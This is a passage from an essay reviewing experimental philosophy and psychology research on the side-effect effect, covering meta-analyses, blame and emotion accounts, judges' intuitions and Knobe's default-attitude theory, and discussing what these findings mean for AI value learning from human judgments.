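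*Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) combined 98 tests of this asymmetry, each comparing a bad outcome with a good or neutral one, with 12,568 participants in all. The average d was 0.64. The small studies reported suspiciously large effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results are missing from the analysis, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.52. For the 16 comparisons that stayed close to the original chairman stories, the average was 0.85, or 0.66 after the same correction. The asymmetry is therefore real, but in these close replications it is at most about half as large as the one *Many Labs 2* found for "intentionally" (1.75).

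Maćkiewicz and colleagues looked for features of the studies that made the asymmetry larger or smaller. The language, the type of scale, the phrasing of the question and the stated chances of the side effect made no significant difference. The asymmetry was no smaller in stories that said the side effect was unlikely, even though we would expect people to deny knowledge of good and bad outcomes alike when nobody in the story is in a position to know that the outcome will happen. The asymmetry was weaker when the norm at stake was not moral, and when the question was about a bystander instead of the agent.

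The bystander studies are the most useful for testing the pragmatic account. "He didn't know" is a familiar excuse, so people may insist that the chairman knew because they don't want to excuse him. But a bystander who merely foresees an outcome has usually done nothing that needs an excuse. Across 16 comparisons that asked about bystanders, the asymmetry was smaller than for agents but still present (d = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.50). About half of these comparisons were not significant individually, and in two the difference went slightly the other way. Still, the overall result suggests that a bad outcome can affect what people say about a mind even when there is nobody to excuse. Since the asymmetry is larger for agents, blame or a reluctance to excuse could account for part of it in their case.

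The effect on judgments of knowledge may matter for value learning, even though knowing about an outcome is different from wanting it. Observers infer what someone wants partly from what they think he believes, as with Ben and his can of anchovies. If they think people know the bad consequences of their actions better than the good ones, they will sometimes misjudge what those people wanted.

### What did he want, and what was he trying to achieve?

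We can be confident that moral valence affects whether people say the chairman acted intentionally, and that reluctance to excuse him is at most part of the reason. For a value-learning system, whether he acted intentionally is less useful to know than what he was trying to achieve and what his attitude to the side effect was.

There is fairly good evidence that moral valence affects how people see the chairman's attitude. In *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, Cova notes that several studies have found that people think the chairman desires to harm the environment but not to help it, although he says in both stories that he doesn't care. Guglielmo and Malle wrote a new help story in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment, and people rated his desire to help at 3.67 on average. The chairman in the original harm story, who says he doesn't care at all, got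 nearly the same rating, 3.55, for his desire to harm.

Perceived desire does not explain the whole side-effect effect. With desire matched in this way, 87% still called the harm intentional and 56% called the help intentional, and Cova reports that later studies replicated the remaining gap. But for value learning, the desire ratings are more worrying than that gap, because a neutral first stage is supposed to record desires. These ratings could still partly reflect word choice, since "He didn't want to harm anyone" is also an excuse, and the cancellation studies tested only "intentionally". People may also be drawing a sensible conclusion about a man who hears a warning and dismisses it, in which case the ratings would not be a mistake.

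The evidence that moral valence changes what people think the chairman was *trying to achieve* is much weaker. The "in order to" sentences don't add to it, because they give profit as his goal in both stories. The most direct result is still Knobe's small experiment with the word "intention", where the gap between harm and help was about five people.

Hernández-Conde and Vicente came across a different reason to doubt that readers always identify goals correctly. They explained the difference between a side effect and a means to an end to 39 people, using the chairman story as an example of a side effect, and then asked them to sort 12 other stories. About 24% of the answers were wrong. In one story, a mayor diverts a river through his city to make the city more beautiful, although someone warns him that heavy rain could cause floods. The city floods and he has to resign. Nearly a quarter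 of the participants said the flood was a means to some end.

Some of them were probably not paying attention, and we can't tell from the figures whether people make this mistake more often about harmful side effects than about helpful ones. If they do, disapproval would be distorting the way people attribute goals itself. If they make it equally often about both, it is ordinary noise, which a value-learning system could reduce by asking more people.

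## Are people making a mistake driven by blame or emotion?

Some psychologists and philosophers think the side-effect effect is a mistake. According to the blame-bias account, people call the harm intentional because they already want to blame the chairman, much as football fans see a deliberate foul whenever an opponent brings someone down. If this is right, anyone who uses human judgments to learn about the people being judged can try to correct for the bias.

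### From blame to intention

The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer built this account on the work of the psychologist Mark Alicke, as Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017) explain in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*. According to Alicke, people often want to blame an agent first, and then interpret what he knew and wanted in a way that justifies the blame. On this account, a reader of the harm story dislikes the chairman's attitude and the damage he does, so she wants to blame him. She also thinks that people deserve more blame for what they control. She therefore interprets the evidence in the way that gives him the most control, and concludes that he harmed the environment intentionally. The help story gives her nothing to blame, so it doesn't set off this process.

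Alicke found a similar pattern in a story about a car accident. People thought the driver had done more to cause the accident if he had been trying to hide cocaine rather than a gift. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, suggests instead that people reasonably expect a man who hides drugs to be more reckless. Guglielmo is not a neutral reviewer, because he and Malle had already argued against the idea that blame distorts judgments of intention. But his point is fair, because a bad fact about someone can be evidence about him as well as make observers want to blame him.

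The blame-bias account makes testable predictions. Alicke says the first reaction to an agent need not be emotional, but emotion can strengthen it. If emotion matters, people who feel less emotion should show a weaker side-effect effect, and angry people should show a stronger one. If researchers change how much people blame an agent without changing what they think he knew and wanted, judgments of intention should change too. People should also start to blame the agent before they decide whether he acted intentionally.

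### Does anger matter?

In 2006, Liane Young and colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area important for emotion. Such patients show emotional deficits in many tasks, but their answers about the chairman showed the usual asymmetry. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, this rules out an explanation based on emotion. Adolescents with psychopathic traits also show the asymmetry.

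However, Díaz and colleagues point out that both groups tend to have exaggerated angry responses. Earlier research had consistently linked anger to blame, so they tested the role of anger in three experiments with paid online volunteers.

In the first study, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about how easily they get angry and then read one of the chairman stories. Hot-tempered people were somewhat less willing than others to call the harm intentional (a correlation of −.27). If anger drove the effect, they should have been more willing.

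In the second experiment, 238 people wrote about either a time they had felt extremely angry or their last trip to buy groceries, and then read both the harm story and the help story. On a 21-point scale, the median gap between a person's two ratings was 16 points in the angry group and 17 in the grocery group. But at least half of each group gave the harm the highest possible rating, which left little room for anger to raise it.

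The third experiment avoided this problem by using agents with better goals, such as a city planner who fights pollution knowing that his plan will increase joblessness. The 215 participants first wrote about something that had made them angry, something that had amused them, or their shopping. The median rating was 6 out of 8, so there was room for it to rise, but the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

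These results are good evidence against the idea that any angry person will see more intention in a harmful side effect. They don't rule out every role for emotion, although the paper's subtitle refers to "affect" in general. The angry group also reported only mild anger. In the second experiment, their median rating was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 0 in the other group, although people gave these ratings at the end, when the feeling may have faded. And they were angry about something in their own lives, which may not affect judgments in the same way as anger at the chairman.

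The writing task did not significantly change how much people blamed the agents either, so the experiments can't show how more blame would affect judgments of intention. Díaz and colleagues accept this and suggest that an unemotional wish to blame may still explain part of the effect.

### Separate explanations for harm and help

Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, argue that emotion does matter, but only when the side effect is harmful. They wrote 40 scenarios, each with a harmful and a helpful version, which other researchers have since used to test language models. Twenty people in a brain scanner rated how intentional each side effect was, and the analysis included 16 of these people. After the scan, participants rated their emotional reaction to each scenario, how much blame or credit the agent deserved, and how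 common it is for people to act that way.

For harmful side effects, people who reported a more negative emotional reaction to a scenario tended to rate the side effect as more intentional. How common they thought the behaviour was made no detectable difference. For helpful side effects, the rarer people thought the behaviour was, the less intentional they rated the side effect, and emotion made no detectable difference. Ngo and colleagues conclude that emotion leads people to say that harm was intentional, while a sense of what people normally do leads them to deny that help was intentional.

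Another of their experiments, with 386 people, supports the idea that the help story needs its own explanation. It added a story about a chairman who doesn't care that his plan will turn a product yellow. People had much weaker emotional reactions to the colour than to the help, so if the strength of emotion fully explained the ratings, they should have rated the colour change as the least intentional. Instead, they rated it as more intentional than the help. In a separate survey, 76% of people who read the help story had a negative attitude towards the chairman. Ngo and colleagues think people withhold credit from him because he is indifferent to something good. If so, the blame-bias account wrongly assumes that the answer about help is unbiased.

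The brain scans add less evidence than the ratings. Among the 16 people, those with more activity in the amygdala, a region often linked to emotion, gave higher intentionality ratings for harm, and their emotional reactions statistically accounted for this link. Ngo and colleagues use this result to answer the study by Young and colleagues, whose patients had intact amygdalas. But Ngo and colleagues analysed only the spots in the amygdala where activity correlated with the intentionality ratings, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Díaz and colleagues add that the amygdala also responds to unfamiliar material that isn't emotional.

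The ratings are also limited because nobody changed what the participants felt. Someone who thinks a harm is very bad may feel worse about it and be more willing to call it intentional, without the feeling causing the judgment. When Díaz and colleagues tried to change people's feelings, the judgments stayed the same.

### Which judgment comes first?

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call theories like Alicke's "blame-early" because they hold that people blame an agent before drawing conclusions about the agent's mind. "Blame-late" theories hold that those conclusions come first. *A Theory of Blame* (2014), by the same three psychologists, describes blame as a judgment that requires warrant, or grounds. This requirement may be why people look for intention before they blame, and it is also why someone who already blames the chairman might exaggerate how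 intentional his action was.

Guglielmo and Malle used path analysis, which compares how well different causal orders fit a set of correlations, and found that judgments of intention came before blame. Participants also answered questions about intention faster than questions about blame, which suggests the same order. Both results count against the blame-bias account, but neither is decisive. People may take longer to answer a question about blame because it is harder, even if they disliked the agent from the start.

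Ngo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a similar method. They compared a model in which emotion leads to blame and then to judgments of intention with one in which judgments of intention come before blame. Both models fitted the data on harm, but the path through blame to intention was significantly stronger.

The timing of the questions may partly explain this result. This kind of comparison tends to favour placing blame between emotion and intention whenever emotion correlates more closely with blame than with intention. Participants rated intention in the scanner, then rated emotion and blame in one session after the scan. Answers people give in the same session often correlate more closely for that reason alone. So this result doesn't outweigh Guglielmo and Malle's.

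A more informative test is to change how much people blame the agent and see whether their judgments of intention change too. When the psychologists Keys and Pizarro varied the agent's character, people changed how much they blamed him but not whether they thought he acted intentionally, which is evidence against the blame-bias account. However, two further studies, in *Inferences about character and motive influence intentionality attributions about side effects*, found that character does affect judgments of intention. When the agent was a good person, people even rated good side effects as more intentional than bad ones.

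The two findings may be compatible, because the second pair of studies also varied what people could infer about the agent's motives. A kind person is more likely to have wanted a good side effect. If people used the agent's character as evidence of what he wanted, their judgments of intention could change without any wish to blame him.

In other cases, too, judgments of intention don't follow blame. Managers in the German survey showed a larger asymmetry than other people, although they did not blame the chairman more. Most people also say that Joe intentionally paid the extra dollar for his smoothie, though he did nothing wrong. A wish to blame him can't explain that answer, so people see at least some unwanted side effects as intentional for another reason.

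### Does thinking harder reduce the effect?

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Perhaps people's first reaction is that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and they correct it if they have time to consider what he wanted. In that case, distracted people should call the harm more intentional, and people who reflect more should call it less intentional. Italian psychologists published tests of both predictions in 2025.

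In *The Dual Process model*, Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether distraction changes judgments of intention. Each participant read eight stories, either all with harmful side effects or all with helpful ones. In the harmful version of one story, a farmer's pesticide harms his neighbour's crop. In the helpful version, his antifungals protect it. Participants rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 7, and some had to remember an easy or hard pattern of dots while doing so. The first experiment had 195 participants. The second had 233, and those remembering dots also had only six seconds to answer.

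In both experiments, the dots lowered the ratings for help but did not significantly change the ratings for harm. In the second experiment, the average for help was 2.84 without dots, 1.71 with an easy pattern and 1.89 with a hard one. For harm, the averages were 4.97, 5.13 and 5.46.

Distraction widened the gap between ratings for harm and help, but mainly by making people less willing to call the help intentional. This fits poorly with the idea that people first want to blame the agent and then correct themselves when they think. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that ratings for harm were already too high to rise much. But the average of about 5 was two points below the top of the scale, which left much more room than in Díaz and colleagues' second experiment.

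The effect on help may not be entirely due to distraction either. The hard pattern didn't lower the ratings any more than the easy one. The researchers also excluded everyone who made more than two mistakes with the dots. Nobody in the groups without dots could be excluded for this reason, so the groups may have differed in how careful or capable their members were.

In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025) gave 172 people the same kind of stories, along with questionnaires about how much they rely on careful analysis and how open they are to evidence against their beliefs. Among people who read about harm, those who scored higher on either questionnaire tended to give lower intentionality ratings (correlations of −.34 and −.32), as did those who took longer to answer (−.41).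 None of these measures was related to ratings among people who read about help.

This time the differences were in the ratings for harm, as the idea of a corrected first reaction predicts. But the researchers did not make anybody think harder, so we can't tell whether reflection lowered the ratings. People who are torn may answer slowly and choose a number near the middle. People who like careful analysis may also prefer the narrower sense of "intentionally", which requires wanting the outcome. If reflection does lower ratings for harm, it is surprising that distraction did not clearly raise them.

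Skill at logic did not correlate significantly with the ratings (r = −.20, roughly 86 people), but the result was too close to the usual threshold for significance to show that skill at logic is irrelevant. An earlier study found a weaker side-effect effect among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist a tempting wrong answer, but Ngo and colleagues could not replicate this.

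Even if reflection lowers the ratings for harm, it lowers them only slightly. Someone whose reliance on careful analysis is one standard deviation above average would rate the harm about 0.3 points lower. The gap between the ratings for harm and help in the same study was 2.4 points.

### Do judges make the same judgments?

Professional judges ought to be good at keeping disapproval out of a decision about intention. Criminal law separates what a defendant did from his state of mind, or *mens rea*. The US Model Penal Code also distinguishes causing harm on purpose from causing it knowingly.

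Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave both chairman stories to 36 French judges with an average of almost 17 years' experience. Of these, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said he helped it intentionally. Legal training seems to protect people from some emotional influences. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that gruesome descriptions of harm influenced judges and attorneys less than they influenced other people. If the side-effect effect came mainly from strong emotion, we would expect it to be weaker in judges, but it was at least as strong as among the people Knobe surveyed in a park.

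Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde then asked whether severe harm seems more intentional than mild harm. They gave 32 other judges a story about a mayor who builds a road to improve traffic and doesn't care about the environment. In one version the work disturbs animals temporarily, and in the other the animals die. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 for the mild version and 5.18 for the severe one. Blame ratings rose from 3.53 to 5.59.

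This severity effect would be harder to defend than the difference between harm and help. One could reasonably say that foreseeing a harmful outcome is enough to make it intentional. But if intention also depends on how bad the harm is, then whether I broke a vase intentionally depends partly on what the vase was worth, as Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde put it. They think the blame-bias account could explain such a result, since people want to blame more when the harm is worse.

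Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, noticed a problem with the mild version. If the animals are soon back to normal, some readers may think that the mayor caused no harm, and therefore none intentionally. The judges may have been distinguishing harm from no harm, which would make the result another instance of the side-effect effect.

Prochownik and colleagues first repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 advanced law students and 80 people without legal training. The students' average agreement that the harm was intentional was 4.20 for the mild version and 4.95 for the severe one. Five students had disagreed because they thought there was no harm. Without them, the mild version's average rose to 4.50, and the difference was no longer significant. But the researchers asked only people who had given a low rating for this explanation, so excluding some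 of them could only raise the average. Among the people without legal training, the averages were 4.48 and 6.00. Only one of them gave this explanation, and a large severity effect remained after that person was excluded.

The second experiment is better evidence. It used four new stories in which even the milder outcome was clearly harmful. In one, patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Neither 194 law students nor 200 other people rated the worse harm as significantly more intentional. But they did not see the two harms as very different in size. The students' average ratings were 5.44 and 5.75 out of 7. A follow-up, *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), made the difference larger and still found no severity effect in legal experts or laypeople.

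These later results make it unlikely that people generally judge worse harms to be more intentional, although nobody has tested the new stories on French judges. They also weaken the blame-bias account a little, because if a wish to blame inflates judgments of intention, a much worse harm should usually inflate them more.

### What would a correction correct?

We can call an answer a mistake only if we have a standard for the right one. Prochownik and colleagues point out that German criminal law has forms of intent that can cover harm a person foresaw but did not want. Someone who says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may be right by that standard, but she is wrong by the Model Penal Code's standard for acting on purpose. Criminal courts have little reason to ask whether anyone *helped* intentionally, so we can't use the law to check whether the usual answer to the other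 story is correct.

Another possible standard is whether people would stand by their answers after noticing that they differ. The French judges read both stories, and 78% still gave different answers. They may not have compared the two carefully, but this is some evidence that the asymmetry isn't just a careless mistake. People may also have a good reason to treat harms differently. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) reports three experiments with 660 people, who judged unjustified harms to be more intentional than justified ones. The paper argues that this need not be irrational, because how someone decided to act is relevant to what he intended.

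The evidence that emotion distorts these judgments is therefore weak. An unemotional wish to blame may distort some of them, but it probably isn't the main cause of the effect. The right way to correct for the effect depends on its cause. If the blame-bias account were right, we should lower people's ratings of how intentional the harm was. If people also withhold credit from the chairman who helps, we should raise their ratings of how intentional the help was. If moral standards are part of what people mean by "intentionally", changing either rating would misreport what they think.

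Choosing different observers also looks like a weak remedy. Calmer people and judges would probably give much the same answers, though more reflective people might rate the harm as slightly less intentional.

Some effects of bad outcomes on judgment are easier to call mistakes. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. Those who knew that harm had happened thought it had been more probable, and so saw the agent as more negligent. A system that learns from human observers could reduce this error by asking them what the agent should have expected, and only then telling them the outcome. That wouldn't remove the side-effect effect, because observers would still hear the vice-president predict the harm before the chairman decides.

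## Are moral standards part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally?

In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that people need a moral standard to work out whether someone acted intentionally, so we should expect people who use the idea correctly to give different answers about the two chairmen. The blame-bias and pragmatic accounts both assume instead that something keeps people's answers from reflecting what they really think about the chairman.

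### Interference or competence?

Knobe argues against the view that ordinary people understand each other in much the same way that scientists understand the world. On this view, people gather evidence about what someone believes and wants, and their approval or disapproval of him does not count as evidence. Defenders of the view know that people often reason badly, so they distinguish the underlying ability, or competence, from other factors that interfere with its use.

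Knobe illustrates the distinction with a man called Bill, whose girlfriend sleeps with John. Bill may then decide that John's poetry was never any good. Jealousy stops him from applying his standards for poetry properly, but the standards are the same as before and don't include sexual behaviour.

A wish to blame plays the role of Bill's jealousy in the blame-bias account, and a worry about how an answer will sound plays it in the pragmatic account. Both accounts predict that the side-effect effect will disappear when researchers remove the interfering factor. Knobe's main argument is that the effect persists in patients with little emotional response, in people with Asperger syndrome, and in people who can condemn the chairman without saying he acted intentionally. He concludes that attempts to remove the interference have failed because there is no interference.

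This argument works by elimination, and the failure of two accounts doesn't show that every account of this kind will fail. Knobe also needed to explain how a moral standard could affect the judgment without anyone making a mistake.

### One rule, two answers

Knobe sets out his explanation for the phrase "in favour of" and expects it to extend to "intentionally" and other expressions. It has three steps:

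1. The observer places the agent's attitude to the outcome on a scale that runs from strongly against to strongly in favour.
2. She sets a default attitude, which is the attitude she expects an agent to have towards an outcome of that kind. For helping the environment, the default is to be at least slightly in favour. For harming it, the default is to be at least slightly against.
3. She compares the two. If the agent's attitude is far enough above the default, she says that he is in favour of the outcome.

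Suppose that 0 on the scale means complete indifference, and that an attitude must be at least 0.5 above the default to count. This table shows the answers the rule gives for "intentionally", using invented numbers for illustration.

| Agent | Attitude | Default | Attitude minus default | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent chairman harms | 0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Indifferent chairman helps | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | No |
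| Regretful chairman harms | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 | No |
| Delighted chairman helps | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | Yes |

The first two chairmen have exactly the same attitude, and the observer applies the same rule to both. Her answers differ because indifference towards harm is more favourable than people expect, while indifference towards help is less favourable than they expect.

Knobe compares this to a teacher who gives an A to any score at least 20 points above the default. If she sets the default at 75% for an easy test and 65% for a hard one, a score of 90% earns an A only on the hard test, even though she isn't biased and hasn't misread the score.

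The other two rows also fit what researchers have found. When the agent deeply regrets a bad side effect but goes ahead anyway, people tend to say that he brought it about unintentionally. Most of Guglielmo and Malle's participants said that the delighted chairman helped intentionally. The finding about regret led Knobe to change his theory. He had thought that people check for separate features, such as whether the agent foresaw the outcome and whether he wanted it. A scale can explain why people judge a regretful chairman differently from an indifferent one, but those two features can't, because both chairmen foresee the harm without wanting it.

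The account can also allow for people's greater reluctance to say that the chairman *intended* the harm, if "intended" requires a wider margin. With a margin of 1 instead of 0.5, neither indifferent chairman would qualify, but the one who causes harm would come closer.

### Judging the act before blaming the agent

Knobe's account seems circular. People normally want to know whether someone acted intentionally before they decide how much to blame him. But if they need a moral judgment to tell whether he acted intentionally, each judgment seems to depend on the other.

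Knobe avoids the circle by distinguishing two moral judgments. The first is about a kind of act. Harming the environment is bad, for example, so people should be at least somewhat against it. A reader could make this judgment before hearing anything about the chairman, and it sets the default. The second is about how much blame the chairman deserves, which the reader judges only after considering what he knew and wanted. This order lets Knobe accept Guglielmo and Malle's evidence that judgments of intention come before blame, and Keys and Pizarro's evidence that changing the amount of blame does not change those judgments.

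An experiment about pens shows that the two judgments can differ. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The rules let administrative assistants take them but tell professors to buy their own, though both groups take them. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 6.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

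Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe used the same kind of story with a good outcome. In Knobe's example, the receptionist had been planning to stab the head of department in the eye with a pen, and the lack of pens prevented the attack. People still see the person who broke the rule as more of a cause. They can't be trying to justify blaming him for the outcome, because the outcome is good. But this result is about causes rather than intentions. It shows only that a judgment of the act can have this kind of influence, not that such a judgment explains people's answers about the chairman.

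Steve Guglielmo objected that researchers rarely, if ever, measure the early moral judgment. He also doubted that it could come first. The chairman's action seems bad partly because he knows about the harm and doesn't care, so a reader must already have considered his state of mind. Knobe replied that the early judgment is quick, unconscious and much simpler than the one Guglielmo describes. For example, someone who sees the professor reach for a pen recognises at once that he is supposed to leave it alone. The observer considers what the agent knows and feels later, when deciding where the agent falls relative to the threshold.

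This answers the charge of circularity but not the complaint about measurement. If nobody measures the early judgment, researchers can only infer it from the answers it is supposed to explain.

### What if people disagree about the harm?

A reader who sees nothing wrong with harming the environment should have a default of about 0. The chairman's indifference is no higher than that default, so she should say that he did not harm the environment intentionally. If Knobe is right, people with different moral views should therefore disagree about whether the chairman acted intentionally, even though they read the same words.

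Knobe reports that in 2009 Tannenbaum and colleagues found that participants with different initial moral judgments about harming the environment disagreed about whether the chairman acted intentionally. Knobe gives no figures for the size of the difference. He also describes a similar result about causes. People who oppose abortion were more inclined than people who support abortion rights to see seeking an abortion as a cause of what happened afterwards.

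Results like these suggest that people respond to the morality of the outcome, rather than to some other difference between the words "harm" and "help". But the results don't favour Knobe's explanation over its rivals. Someone who thinks the harm is worse also wants to blame the chairman more and has more reason to avoid excusing him, so the blame-bias and pragmatic accounts predict the same disagreement. And because researchers can't assign moral views at random, the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their answers.

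Whichever account is right, a system that learned from such answers would be learning partly about the observers' own values.

### From attitudes to alternatives

A scale of attitudes can't explain the answers about the pens, because people were judging what caused the problem, not what anyone wanted. Knobe therefore treats the default as one example of a more general process. People make sense of what happened by comparing it with only a few of the things that might have happened instead. If we see a dented car, we may think of the same car without the dent, but we don't think of it floating in the air. Knobe proposes that moral judgments help determine which alternatives seem relevant. When the chairman is indifferent to helping the environment, we compare him with someone who would like to help it, not with someone who would try to avoid helping.

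This idea applies to judgments that have little to do with attitudes. Whether one event caused another depends on whether the second would have happened without the first, and whether someone acted freely depends on whether he could have chosen otherwise. If people's moral views affect which alternatives they take seriously, those views should influence both kinds of judgment.

The philosopher Peter Menzies pointed out a gap in this explanation. There would have been no problem if the professor had not taken a pen, but there would also have been no problem if the assistant had not taken one. Both statements are true, so morality can't be changing which of them people believe. Hitchcock and Knobe had suggested that people are more willing to imagine a normal event in place of an abnormal one than the reverse. On this view, people imagine the professor following the rule, but don't imagine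 the assistant leaving a pen that he was allowed to take.

Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (2015), tested the role of alternatives more directly. They removed the moral information from the stories and asked participants to describe what the agent could have done differently. Sytsma (2020), in *Resituating the Influence of Relevant Alternatives on Attributions*, reports that describing these alternatives affected a range of judgments in a similar way to changing the morality of what the agent did.

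This is better evidence for Knobe's proposal than the disagreements between people with different moral views, because the researchers changed what participants thought about. But asking what someone could have done differently may suggest that he should have, which would bring a moral judgment back into the neutral story. Sytsma (2023) says in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* that the result "looks like compelling evidence" about judgments of cause, and then re-examines it.

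### Where exactly is the default?

The journal printed Knobe's article with more than two dozen short commentaries and his reply. In one commentary, Joseph Ulatowski and Justus Johnson complain that nobody has said exactly where the default lies. They think this makes some people's answers look incoherent, such as those of Nichols and Ulatowski's participants who called neither side effect intentional. They say the account implies that these people expect an agent to favour both harming and helping the environment.

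The account doesn't have to imply this. In the numerical example, a reader who keeps the ordinary defaults but requires a margin of 1 would say "no" to both stories. People who say "yes" to both may think that anyone who knowingly goes ahead is somewhat in favour of the result. If they place both chairmen at +1.5, both are far enough above the default for a "yes".

But defending the account in this way makes it harder to test. If we can choose the attitude, the default and the margin after seeing someone's answers, we can explain any answers she gives. To test the account, researchers have to measure the attitude and the default separately, as later experiments tried to do.

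Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked what determines the default. If blame or emotion sometimes does, the accounts Knobe rejects might be part of his own. Sinnott-Armstrong also wanted positive evidence that people think about the relevant alternatives, since they might merely accept them as relevant when someone else raises them. He suggested testing people's memory, because someone who has imagined an alternative may later misremember words about it as part of the story.

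Knobe answered that researchers can already test the account in two ways. They can use it to make predictions about ideas that nobody has studied yet, such as whether someone "chose" an option. They can also ask people to complete sentences that begin "If only...", and such studies have found that moral judgments influence the alternatives people mention. These are reasonable tests of whether morality affects which alternatives seem relevant, but they don't rule out blame or emotion as part of the reason it does.

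### What people should feel, or what they usually feel?

The default is the attitude people "expect", but "expect" has two meanings. We may expect someone to care about the environment because he should, or because most people do. Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin give the example of someone who thinks eating meat is immoral but knows that most people disagree. If her default is what people should feel, a stranger who is indifferent to eating meat will seem to her to favour it. If it is what people usually feel, his indifference is what she expected. Kreps and Monin think that Knobe relies too much on what people should feel, and that both meanings matter.

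Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley drew the stronger conclusion that, if the default is just an expectation, morality matters only because it affects what we expect, and any other firm expectation should work the same way. They tested this with stories about a chess player who moves her queen to set up a checkmate. In one version, the move also captures her opponent's rook. In the other, it lets her opponent capture one of the player's rooks. She doesn't care about the rook in either version. Players normally want to keep their rooks, so more people should say that she lost her rook intentionally than that she captured her opponent's intentionally.

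The answers leaned that way, but the difference was not significant with 124 participants (p = .08), and this was the clearest result from several such studies. The original chairman stories produced a highly significant difference with only 33 participants. Expectations about chess may be weaker than moral ones, or expectation may not be the whole explanation.

Knobe accepted the suggestion that people combine moral and statistical expectations. He thought it made his thesis more radical, because there would then be no separate point at which morality enters the judgment. Phillips and Knobe later developed the idea in *The psychological representation of modality* (2018). They argue that judgments about morality, probability and physical law often have the same impact because people use all three when they think about what is possible.

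Even so, what is usual can't be the only thing that matters. In another version of the pen story, the assistants never take pens and the professors always do. People still say the professor caused the problem.

What we can learn about the agent depends on which meaning of "default" we use. If the default is what people usually feel, an agent whose attitude is above it is unusual. If it is what the observer thinks people should feel, the same judgment depends partly on the observer's own values, and another observer could disagree without being wrong about the agent.

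### Which part of the judgment is moral?

Knobe ended his article by saying that we are moralising creatures "through and through". Stephen Stich and Tomasz Wysocki replied that his account doesn't support this. In that account, Knobe says that moral views set the default, but not that they affect where the observer places the chairman on the scale. Similarly, the teacher's opinion of the test affects which scores earn an A, but not the scores themselves.

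Knobe conceded the point and defended a narrower claim, that people can't judge whether someone acted intentionally using only a non-moral ability. An observer who knows that someone's attitude is 0 still needs something to compare it with before making that judgment. Even if this claim is true, people could have a neutral view of the chairman's attitude, which is what a neutral first stage of value learning would need.

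The philosopher Thomas Scanlon also thought that readers of both stories see the chairman's mind in the same way. He distinguished the same two meanings of "intentionally" that Nichols and Ulatowski found, knowing about an outcome and aiming at it. He thought readers answer the question that matters morally in their story. Because praise requires aiming at the outcome and blame does not, in his view readers of the harm story judge whether the chairman knew about the harm, while readers of the help story judge whether he was aiming to help.

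Knobe replied that Scanlon's explanation covers only one word. Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, had argued that the same asymmetry occurs with many other expressions, so Scanlon would have to find a similar double meaning in each of them. That makes his explanation more complicated than Knobe's, but he could still be right about "intentionally".

Florian Cova, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob accept that moral standards affect how people use a wide range of words, but not that these standards affect how people understand the chairman's mind. They compare these words to "many". Cova and Paul Egré told people about a fire in a school with ten children, in which five died and five escaped. Most agreed that many children had died, but not that many had survived. This difference is no reason to think that morality had affected their ability to count.

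Cova, Dupoux and Jacob then tested how people understand the chairman by asking them to predict what he would do next. They gave 40 people one of the two chairman stories and added a choice between three programmes that would all make the same hundreds of millions of dollars. Programme A would not affect the environment, B would harm it and C would help it. B and C would each cost ten dollars more than A, and nobody would find out that the company was responsible for any effect on the environment.

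If readers of the harm story thought that the chairman wanted to harm the environment, they should have expected him to spend the ten dollars on B. None of them did; 90% chose A and 10% chose C. Of those who read the help story, 80% chose A, 10% B and 10% C. The high ratings that Guglielmo and Malle's participants gave for his desire to harm the environment may therefore be weaker evidence of what people think he wants than they appear.

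In his reply, Knobe suggested that people may never form a neutral view of someone's attitude, and may only think of it as above or below the default. He asked what they would use a neutral view for. One plausible use is prediction, because what the chairman does next depends on what he wants, not on how far this is from what he ought to want. Most participants correctly predicted that he would save the ten dollars.

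The experiment was small, and its participants had an easy task because the chairman had told them he cared only about profit. Observers who had to work out his attitude from his behaviour might still let their disapproval affect where they place him on the scale.

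## Is it badness that matters, or what breaking a norm reveals?

People may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from the fact that the chairman went ahead, rather than letting disapproval distort their view of him. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, illustrate this with academic gowns. Graduation speakers are supposed to wear gowns, so when a speaker wears one, we don't conclude that she loves gowns. If she wears hers to a café, we look for an explanation in her beliefs or desires. She may have the date wrong, or want to look scholarly.

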